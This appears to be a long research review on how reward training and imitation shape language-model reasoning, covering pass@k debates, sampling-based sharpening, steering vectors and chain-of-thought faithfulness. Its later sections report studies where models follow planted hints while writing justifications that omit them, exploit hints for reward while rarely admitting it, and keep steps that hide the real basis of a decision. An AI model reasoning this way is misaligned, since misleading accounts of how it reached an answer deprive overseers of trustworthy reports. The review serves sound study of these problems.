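The solutions a model had imitated beforehand also affected how much it gained from reward. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of a base model on long solutions that included checking and backtracking, and others on short solutions. Rewarding correct answers then raised the scores of the models trained on long solutions by several points, but raised the others very little. They found that reward could work without this fine-tuning, but less efficiently, which agrees with the Countdown experiments on Llama.

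### Rewards made from text

A developer who has a reference answer can reward the model without a checker. The model writes its steps, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer, or the logarithm of that probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on mathematics problems with short answers and on long proofs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, including the length of its written steps in tokens.

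| Training | Right answers on MATH | Steps on MATH | Steps before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 222 | 226 |
| Reward for a right answer | 55.9% | 452 | – |
| Probability of the reference answer | 56.5% | 429 | 225 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 56.8% | 381 | 5 |
| Imitating the answer, with no steps | 18.3% | 5 | 5 |

On MATH, all three rewards worked about equally well when the model always took its most likely token. With random sampling, the model trained with the log-probability reward fell to 44.2%, while the model rewarded for right answers stayed at 55.4%.

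On proofs, the probability reward taught the model almost nothing. If a model gives each token of a 100-token proof a probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no set of steps can raise that enough to matter. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward avoids this problem, because doubling the probability always adds 0.69 to the reward. But with that reward the model stopped writing steps, leaving only five tokens of formatting, and it predicted the proofs no better than a model trained by plain imitation.

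Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower log-probabilities at the start of training, so shorter reasoning earned more reward. On MATH, the reasoning steps shrank and then recovered, but the steps written before proofs shrank and did not recover. Forcing the model to keep those steps made its predictions worse. With far more training, a related method has beaten imitation on long answers, so the steps might eventually become useful. In these runs, though, training with the same reward preserved written reasoning only where it helped to predict the answer.

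The gradient of the log-probability reward shows how close such training is to imitation:

∇J = E[ log p(a\* | q, s) · ∇ log p(s | q) + ∇ log p(a\* | q, s) ]

The formula combines reward with imitation. Its first term rewards the model for writing steps that make the reference answer more likely. Its second term trains the model to imitate the reference answer, given those steps.

Qingxiu Dong and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary text in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025). The model reads part of a document, writes out some reasoning and predicts the next token, earning a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document. They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. After training, the model correctly predicted about 24% of the hardest tokens in a set of mathematical text, compared with about 20%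 for the original model predicting without first writing out reasoning.

*RLP* (2025), by Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia, replaces the all-or-nothing match with a measure of how much a thought helps:

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here c is a thought that the model writes before the token xₜ, and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the same token without a thought. Suppose the copy gives "15" a probability of 0.2 after "3x + 4 = 19, so 3x =". A thought that raises this to 0.8 earns log 4, or about 1.39, and one that lowers it to 0.1 earns about −0.69. A thought that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero, however long it is.

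The method needs no answer key, so it can use almost any document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to an intermediate checkpoint of Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, using 250 million tokens. The resulting model averaged 61.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 42.8% for the finished base model, which had been trained on about 200 billion more tokens. Some of that gain may come simply from learning to write out reasoning before answering, which improves scores on these tests and which a base model may not do by default.

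RLP applies its updates only to the thoughts, so the gradient has no term for copying the document, and the method counts as training by reward. But the reward depends entirely on how well the model predicts text that others wrote, which pretraining also measures. If the next line of a document is wrong, RLP rewards a thought that helps the model predict the error.

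## Can reward produce reasoning that the starting model almost never wrote?

A language model almost never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so reward could in principle reinforce almost any reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice when the reasoning is extremely rare at the start. Some argue that reward-based training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Others argue that long enough training produces solutions that the starting model would never have written in practice.

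### What hundreds of attempts show

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on rewards for correct answers, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and then usually overtook them. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's results changed as the team trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

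| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model's success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

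By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new patterns of reasoning, whereas current reward-based training does not. They attribute this limit of reward-based training to the huge number of possible texts. A model can explore them only because pretraining has taught it which ones make sense, but its samples then stay close to what it learned in pretraining, and most that stray further are nonsense and earn no reward.

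Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the starting model failed every time, while the trained one usually succeeded. They write that this holds however many attempts the starting model gets, but their graphs stop at 256 attempts. On some mathematics tests, long training reduced the range of problems the model solved, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had already imitated long reasoning before this training.

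The experiments described earlier also give mixed evidence. During Ring-Zero's training, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off. In the synthetic arithmetic experiments, reward raised pass@128 only on problems at the model's "edge of competence".

### Twenty steps in a row

A model can fail to reach a solution even when it can already do every step in it. In a 20-step problem, for example, the model might have the same chance of getting each step right, but a single mistake would make the answer wrong.

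| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | effectively 0 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | more than 99.9% |

If a solution takes 20 steps, training that raises the chance of writing each step correctly from 10% to 95% takes the model from one success in 10²⁰ attempts to more than one in three. The starting model would almost certainly fail every attempt at any practical k, so pass@k would indicate a new ability even though that model already wrote each correct step one time in ten. The puzzles in *ProRL* that the starting model never solved may be examples of this, since many need long answers.

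The same arithmetic weakens one of Yue and colleagues' own arguments. They measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found them about as likely as the more probable of the base model's own solutions. They concluded that the base model could already produce this reasoning. The test covered only two AIME problems, and its measure, called perplexity, averages over tokens:

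perplexity = exp( − (1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the base model gives a probability of 1 to 980 tokens of a 1,000-token solution and 0.1 to each of the other 20, the solution's perplexity is exp(20 × 2.303 / 1,000), or about 1.05, barely above the minimum of 1. Yet the model would write that exact solution only once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. Low perplexity shows that most of the tokens are likely, but the few unlikely ones may decide whether the answer is right.

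Whether a new combination of known steps counts as new reasoning depends partly on the definition. Measuring how rare the individual steps were before training is more useful, but this is hard to do in ordinary language because the same step can be worded in many ways.

### Chess puzzles with known right moves

Chess avoids that difficulty because each position allows only a few dozen moves, and a puzzle has one best move at each turn. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) used chess to follow individual moves through all the usual stages of training, in models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

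The researchers pretrained the models on human games from the chess website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning. To make this reasoning, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters played out several continuations from each position, and a program merged these into a tree and wrote out the branches one after another, followed by the best continuation as the answer. Finally, the researchers applied GRPO to about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

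A model's loss on human games at the end of pretraining strongly predicted its puzzle score after reward. The rank correlation between low loss and a high score rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the team considered larger amounts of reward training. They summarised the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C is the computing power used for reward training, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount. On puzzles of medium to high difficulty, the fitted curve predicts that lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the score from about 24% to 30%. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and this gain depends more on the amount of pretraining text than on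 model size. The straight-line relation with log C is approximate, because scores must eventually level off.

The formula also suggests how to divide computing power between pretraining and reward. Reward should get about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the larger budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. Scores change little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than either figure. These shares are meant to maximize success on one attempt. For all but the smallest of the models compared, reward hardly changed success within 16 attempts (pass@16), and spending the same computing power on more pretraining often raised it more.

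To measure how reward changed the probabilities of individual moves, the researchers had a 50-million-parameter model write 128 reasoning traces for each position and averaged the probabilities it then gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, reward mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, which the researchers call tail discovery. It also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already likely, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

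In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Training with reward then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial share.

A probability just below 5% is rare only by some standards. A model that gives a move a 4% probability will play it at least once in 16 attempts almost half the time, so Yue and colleagues would count that move as something the model could already do. But the model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves only about once in 15,600 attempts, so 256 attempts would usually not produce a solution. Raising the probability of each move could therefore produce a solution that looks new, even though the model could already play each move in it.

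The traces contain moves but no language, and every model imitated such traces before receiving any reward. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether reward can get a model to start writing out its reasoning. Training also widened the models' search more than it deepened it, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. A rare but useful argument in ordinary language is probably harder to find by chance than a rare move among a few dozen.

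### Sharpening a model without training it

If reward only concentrates a model on solutions that it already considers likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea. Instead of drawing a whole solution y with the base model's probability p(y | x), they aimed to draw it with a probability proportional to

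p(y | x)^α, with α = 4

A solution that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, applies the exponent to one token at a time, which can favor a different opening than applying it to whole solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. The second opening has a total probability of 60%, and applying an exponent of 4 token by token raises that to 84%. Applying the same exponent to whole solutions gives the first opening 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the second 2 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0162. The first opening's share is then 61%, because it leads to the most likely complete solution.

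Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated the result by repeated revision. The model writes a block of text, returns to a random earlier point and writes a new continuation from there. A formula then compares the likelihood of the two versions and sets the chance of keeping the new one. The model makes ten such revisions before moving to the next block. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

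| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sampling from the sharpened distribution | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, sharpening achieved 87% of GRPO's gain with no training and no answer key. But low temperature alone achieved 67%, which means much of the gap between the base model and the trained one came from the randomness of ordinary sampling. Sharpening scored higher than GRPO on programming, but GRPO had trained the model only on mathematics. Sharpening's revisions also required almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster method that did at least as well as this one in 13 of 16 comparisons.

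Sharpening did not work as well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the same sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. It raised their scores on MATH-500 by two or three points, but on recent AIME problems it gave no consistent improvement over low-temperature sampling or over always choosing the most likely token. It also made the 4-billion-parameter model repeat itself or fail to reach an answer more often. GRPO nearly doubled that model's AIME score.

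The chess researchers made a similar comparison with their own models. If reward training only sharpened the model's move probabilities, a single exponent should turn the probabilities from before training into those from after it. The best single exponent was 1.35, and it explained only 17% of the change. Even with a separate exponent for each position, sharpening typically explained about half of the change.

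### A few decisions change the rest

Sharpening may fail on hard problems because a model's most likely choice is sometimes wrong, and a higher exponent then makes the mistake more common. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that sharpening mainly alters a few positions where the base model is uncertain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the positions where reward had changed the most likely token and tested how much those changes mattered.

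They ran the base model and its GRPO-trained version side by side. They sampled from the base model as usual when both models ranked the same next token highest, and used the trained model's token at the other positions, about 4% of the total. The table gives the average success rate on 120 AIME problems for this method and some simpler ones.

| Who chooses the tokens | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
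| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with its likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Part of this came from the opening, since the trained model's version of every response began with "Alright", which helped much as "Okay" helped the Olmo base model earlier. More than half came from later choices. About three-quarters of these were ordinary changes of wording, and only a small share were words such as "Wait". "Wait" helps only where there is something to check. When the researchers forced the base model to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule, the model's score fell to 4.5%.

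A few borrowed tokens can have a large effect because the base model continues from each one. With them, its responses nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

The combined method also complicates the evidence from large numbers of attempts. At pass@256 the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which by itself suggests that reward added nothing, but the combination solved 67.5%. Reward had apparently taught the model some useful choices but also made its solutions less varied, which hid the benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not call the combination's solutions new reasoning paths, since two models produced them together. The lead over the base model could still be due to chance. The result does show that a trained model's pass@k can understate what it learned.

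### How to reason, or when?

If reward mostly changes a few decisions, the base model may already be able to check a result or abandon a failed approach, and need to learn only when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They first had each reasoning model solve problems and recorded its internal activity. A small network then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 types based on that activity. For each type, the team trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes it more likely to write that type of sentence. The base model then wrote solutions using these vectors. Whenever the two models preferred different tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add, but the base model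 still chose the token. The table compares three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH-500 on its own.

| Reasoning model | Training after the base model | Its score | Steered base model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward only | 95.8% | 81.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
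| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reward | 98.3% | 66.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests and all model sizes, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reward. It recovered about 8% for the four distilled models, or 11% with QwQ-32B included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use the reasoning skills it has, while distillation also changes the skills themselves. Using a random type of vector cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of skill mattered.

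Recovery was below average on harder problems. For the two larger reward-trained models, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two tests with competition problems, which leaves up to about half of their gain on those tests unexplained by timing. The steered model also got more than timing from the reasoning model, because Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce that model's tokens. They acknowledge that poor recovery for the distilled models might mean only that the method failed to find the right vectors.

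*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a case that timing alone does not explain. The researchers computed a steering vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it to the related reasoning model made that model backtrack. Neither this vector nor one computed from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The base model represented something relevant to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. The reasoning model was trained by distillation, so the finding fits the claim that distillation changes more than timing.

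Training with reward may need to change very little inside a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single trained vector added at one layer often recovered a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model.

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared reward and imitation more directly. It trained the same OLMo 2 model on the same school-level mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Fine-tuning moved the model's token probabilities much further from their starting values, and did so early in training. It also changed the weights more, particularly in middle layers that earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. The fine-tuned model gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the GRPO model, and generally lost more on tests of knowledge.

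However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about fifty times higher for fine-tuning than for GRPO. GRPO became unstable at higher rates and fine-tuning achieved little at lower ones, so Rajani and colleagues could not use the same rate for both. Some of the difference must come from the larger updates. They also froze parts of the model to test whether the changes in those layers caused the loss of knowledge, but the results were inconclusive.

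### How much information does each signal supply?

A broader argument is that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do, because it delivers far more information for the same computing power. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token to which it gave a probability of one half supplies one bit, so 10,000 such tokens supply 10,000 bits. A reward of 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit for a whole solution, even if it is 10,000 tokens long. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per solution.

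The 1,000-token solution from earlier also gives a way to compare the contributions of pretraining and reward. A program picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Pretraining raises this to 10⁻²⁰, a gain of about 16,500 bits. If reward then raises the probability of each of the 20 uncertain tokens to 95%, the whole solution's probability becomes 36%, a further gain of 65 bits. By this measure, reward contributes 0.4% of the total gain.

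Those 65 bits are still the difference between a model that never solves the problem and one that solves it in a third of its attempts. Much of the information from pretraining concerns spelling, grammar and facts that are irrelevant to a given problem, whereas reward targets the choices that decide whether the answer is right. In the AIME experiment, 4% of the tokens made up most of the difference, which illustrates how much a small amount of information can matter. Counting bits therefore supports the claim that pretraining supplies most of the information needed to produce a possible solution, but it is a poor measure of how useful the remaining information is.

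How developers divide their spending between pretraining and reward doesn't settle the question either. A company should move computing power from pretraining to reward until a little more of either would help equally, as in the chess study's best split. Its spending then reflects the value of the last hour of computing in each stage, not the value of the whole stage.

A second reason to think imitation matters is that people can mostly follow the reasoning of current models, despite some odd phrases. A reward for the final answer doesn't require the steps to make sense to a person, so if such training had remade a model's reasoning, the text could have drifted into private abbreviations or strings of unrelated words. That it's still readable suggests that models rely heavily on the language they learned by imitation.

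This argument counts against a complete transformation, but readability has other causes too. Developers often select for it. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for consistent language when it trained R1, and accepted slightly lower performance. Ordinary language may also be an efficient way to keep track of a long calculation, in which case reward would do little to push the model away from it.

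A model's reasoning can also change in ways that its readable text doesn't show. A chess player who has improved greatly may still explain a move in a beginner's terms, even though they used quite different judgement to choose it. Similarly, a language model does a lot of computation before each token, and reward can change how it weighs the possible next steps without changing the vocabulary it uses to write them.

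## Does either signal make the written steps match how the answer was reached?

Written steps are faithful when they reflect what determined the model's answer. Neither signal measures this, because the imitation loss and the rewards described so far depend only on the text. Two models that write the same words get the same score, even if one used the steps to reach its answer and the other's answer was fixed before it wrote them.

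The signals favour different kinds of text. Imitation favours text that resembles people's explanations, which people usually tidy up afterwards. A textbook solution leaves out the author's failed attempts, and a student who copied the answer can still write a neat derivation. Ratings favour text that convinces the rater. A check on the final answer favours steps that help reach the correct answer and does not penalise steps that do no harm.

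### Two kinds of test

Nobody can read a model's full computation, so researchers test the written steps indirectly. They can damage the steps and see whether the answer changes, or plant a hint in the question and see whether the steps mention it. The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a note beside the apples problem gives the answer as 10 and influences the model, which writes "23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 7 = 10". Deleting those steps might well change the answer, even though they don't mention the note.

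In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the written steps of a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the steps made little difference, which is evidence against the model hiding information in their phrasing.

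The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints about the answer to the prompts they gave models such as GPT-3.5. The models changed their answers to match the hints and wrote justifications that didn't mention them.

### Reasoning models and planted hints

Models trained to reason at length do better on the hint test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, James Chua and Owain Evans added cues to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the suggested option. They then used a judge model to check whether the model had written that the cue affected its choice, and did not count answers that only repeated the cue.

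| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model scored near zero. Models switch answers 10% to 30% of the time with a cue and 1% to 5% of the time without one, so the cue may not have caused every switch.

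The reward for correct answers may not be what makes these models mention cues more often, because they differ from the others in other ways too. Their reasoning is often two to five times as long, which leaves more room to mention a cue, although they still did better when Chua and Evans penalised false mentions. A Llama model that had only imitated DeepSeek-R1's text mentioned the professor in 48% of cases, while the original Llama almost never did. Imitation can therefore pass on the habit of mentioning cues, at least in part, though the same model mentioned the black square only 9% of the time.

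A later study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation. Young suggests that differences in training may explain it, but the models differ in too many ways for the study to identify which differences matter. Acknowledgment also varied by hint. Models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same option before only 35.5% of the time.

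The figures also depend on how acknowledgements are detected. Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7% of the influenced cases, while a keyword search backed by three other models found one in 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%, but first under the keyword method, with 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in an earlier one by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. These percentages are best used for comparisons within one study.

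According to Young, Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that were trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 responses influenced by a hint for words that refer to it. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5% they appeared only in the final answer. Some final answers may be too short to mention the hint. Preference training of the final text could also be a cause, but DeepSeek trained R1's summaries that way, and Young still found references to the hint in 72.5% of R1's answers.

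### Judges mark down the admission

Chua and Evans suspected that reward models discourage such admissions, so they ran the comparison mentioned earlier. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, rated how well two replies with the same answer followed the user's instructions. It usually favoured the less faithful reply, which left out the cue's influence. Some prompts had told the model not to let an argument bias it, which would justify a lower rating for an admission, but GPT-4o showed the same preference with the professor and black-square cues, where the prompt contained no such instruction.

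Such a preference could make admissions less common during preference training. If a reward model favoured the omission 63% to 71% of the time, as GPT-4o did, and β were 0.5, then under the formula for the optimum given earlier, admissions would fall from half of such replies to between 14% and 26%. GPT-4o is only a stand-in, so the calculation shows a possible effect, not what happened to any commercial model.

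Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, used actual reward models. In one task, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an algebra problem along with its solution and told it to solve the problem without using that solution. In another, the model had to fill in a pronoun in a sentence about someone's profession while avoiding stereotypes. The table shows the results when a reward model picked the best of 16 replies.

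| | One reply | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: right answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: replies that admit using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: replies that admit using the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The algebra result is weaker than it looks because selection also raised accuracy when the prompt held an unrelated solution, and the advantage from having the real one shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. For pronouns, the profession's effect on the answer grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, far more than the admissions did. Training on the reward model's preferences increased the cue's effect in seven of eight comparisons, again without a matching rise in admissions.

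A reward model receives only the prompt and the reply, so it can't distinguish an honest derivation from one written to fit the answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore removed a cue from the prompt, checked whether the language model's answer changed, and gave the reward model that information. This reduced misleading explanations, but researchers must know in advance which cue to test.

### Easy questions leave the steps idle

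Rewarding correct answers should make the answer depend on the steps when the model needs them to get it right. The 2023 results fit this. Lanham's model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without steps, and the steps had almost no effect on its answers there. The steps affected its answers most on AQuA, where they raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found the same pattern after altering one step in the reasoning of Google's Gemma models and having them continue. Altered wording in GSM8K solutions carried through to the answer 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty accounted for nearly all of the explained variation, and the type of alteration for less than 1%.

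In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could predict the answer long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the model once the answer was predictable saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, compared with 30% on graduate-level science, with similar accuracy. However, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the classifiers' predictions also changed substantially, so those passages were probably related to how the model reached its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, then write further steps that don't change its probability.

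Steps that a model didn't use to reach its answer can still be correct. A model that has memorized 5! = 120 can write out the multiplication correctly, but those steps aren't evidence of how it reached the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed the dependence through training. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured

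CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when it has written only the first k of its T reasoning tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token on, CIR is zero. If it stays at 0.1 for half the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

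CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, even though training generally raised accuracy. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The team then trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant to the answer and uninformative to an outside reader, direct answering did about 5 points better on average. On the rest, reasoning first did 18 points better. The reward had therefore kept the answer dependent on the steps mainly on tasks where reasoning first improved accuracy.

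### Vestigial reasoning

Training can leave useless steps in place because reward reinforces whatever tends to accompany right answers, useful or not. People call these leftover steps vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or deny loan applications under a hidden rule. Suppose the rule rewards approving Canadians and denying Americans. Early in training, the model discusses an applicant's income, approves the loan, and earns a reward because the applicant is Canadian. The update makes both the approval and the discussion of income more likely. Over time, the model learns to decide directly from nationality. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and once the model is nearly always right, there are almost no differences, so nothing removes the discussion of income. When the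 researchers made the trained model decide without writing any steps, its decisions were mostly the same.

A perverse rule can even favour the wrong explanation. If a model is rewarded for approving only applicants with a negative income, then when it mentions income it will usually draw the sensible conclusion and get no reward. Explanations that discuss something else are rewarded more often, so training makes them more common.

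One objection is that ordinary training on correct answers may remove most of this useless reasoning. Some of the best-known examples came from unfamiliar test conditions, or from training that also penalised the reasoning itself. Another objection is that a small length penalty would remove the useless text. In the loan task, though, such a penalty might remove the steps altogether, and elsewhere it could push a model to pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable words. It could also make models less likely to admit that a cue influenced them. When Chua and Evans chose the shorter of two replies, it was the one that omitted the cue 69% to 82% of the time. Leftover text may also still have some value as a record of what the model used to consider.

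It is unclear how much vestigial text large models write, but Ring-Zero's score rose after its developers cut redundant reasoning, which suggests that there was plenty. Rewarding correct answers also seems to do little to make the written reasoning faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how far each step depended on earlier text that it didn't logically need, and found that this dependence was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correct answers. By the covariance rule given earlier, rewarding correctness has very little effect on a trait that barely varies with it.

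### Training on steps that mean nothing

If written steps can be useless to a trained model, they may not need to make sense in training either. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes, where software can check every step. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of a standard search algorithm's steps and then the path. For a second set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search record of a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes solved and, in brackets, the share of those solutions with a fully valid search record.

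| Training text | Tree-like mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct records | 79.9% (97.7%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Correct records, then GRPO | 89.6% (98.2%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Shuffled records, then GRPO | 99.5% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

Irrelevant records helped at least as much as correct ones. On the cave-like mazes, reward led the model to solve an additional third of all the mazes, while the share of valid records roughly halved. A model can evidently benefit from writing intermediate text whose apparent meaning is unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning, because shuffling only some of the records lowered accuracy and shuffling them all restored it.

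These models were small and trained only on mazes, and the check was strict because one illegal move anywhere in a record of thousands of tokens made the whole record invalid. The team reports largely consistent results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar outcome for question answering, where fine-tuning on incorrect steps worked better than fine-tuning on correct ones. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1's meandering reasoning produced the most accurate student models, although users rated that reasoning the least interpretable.

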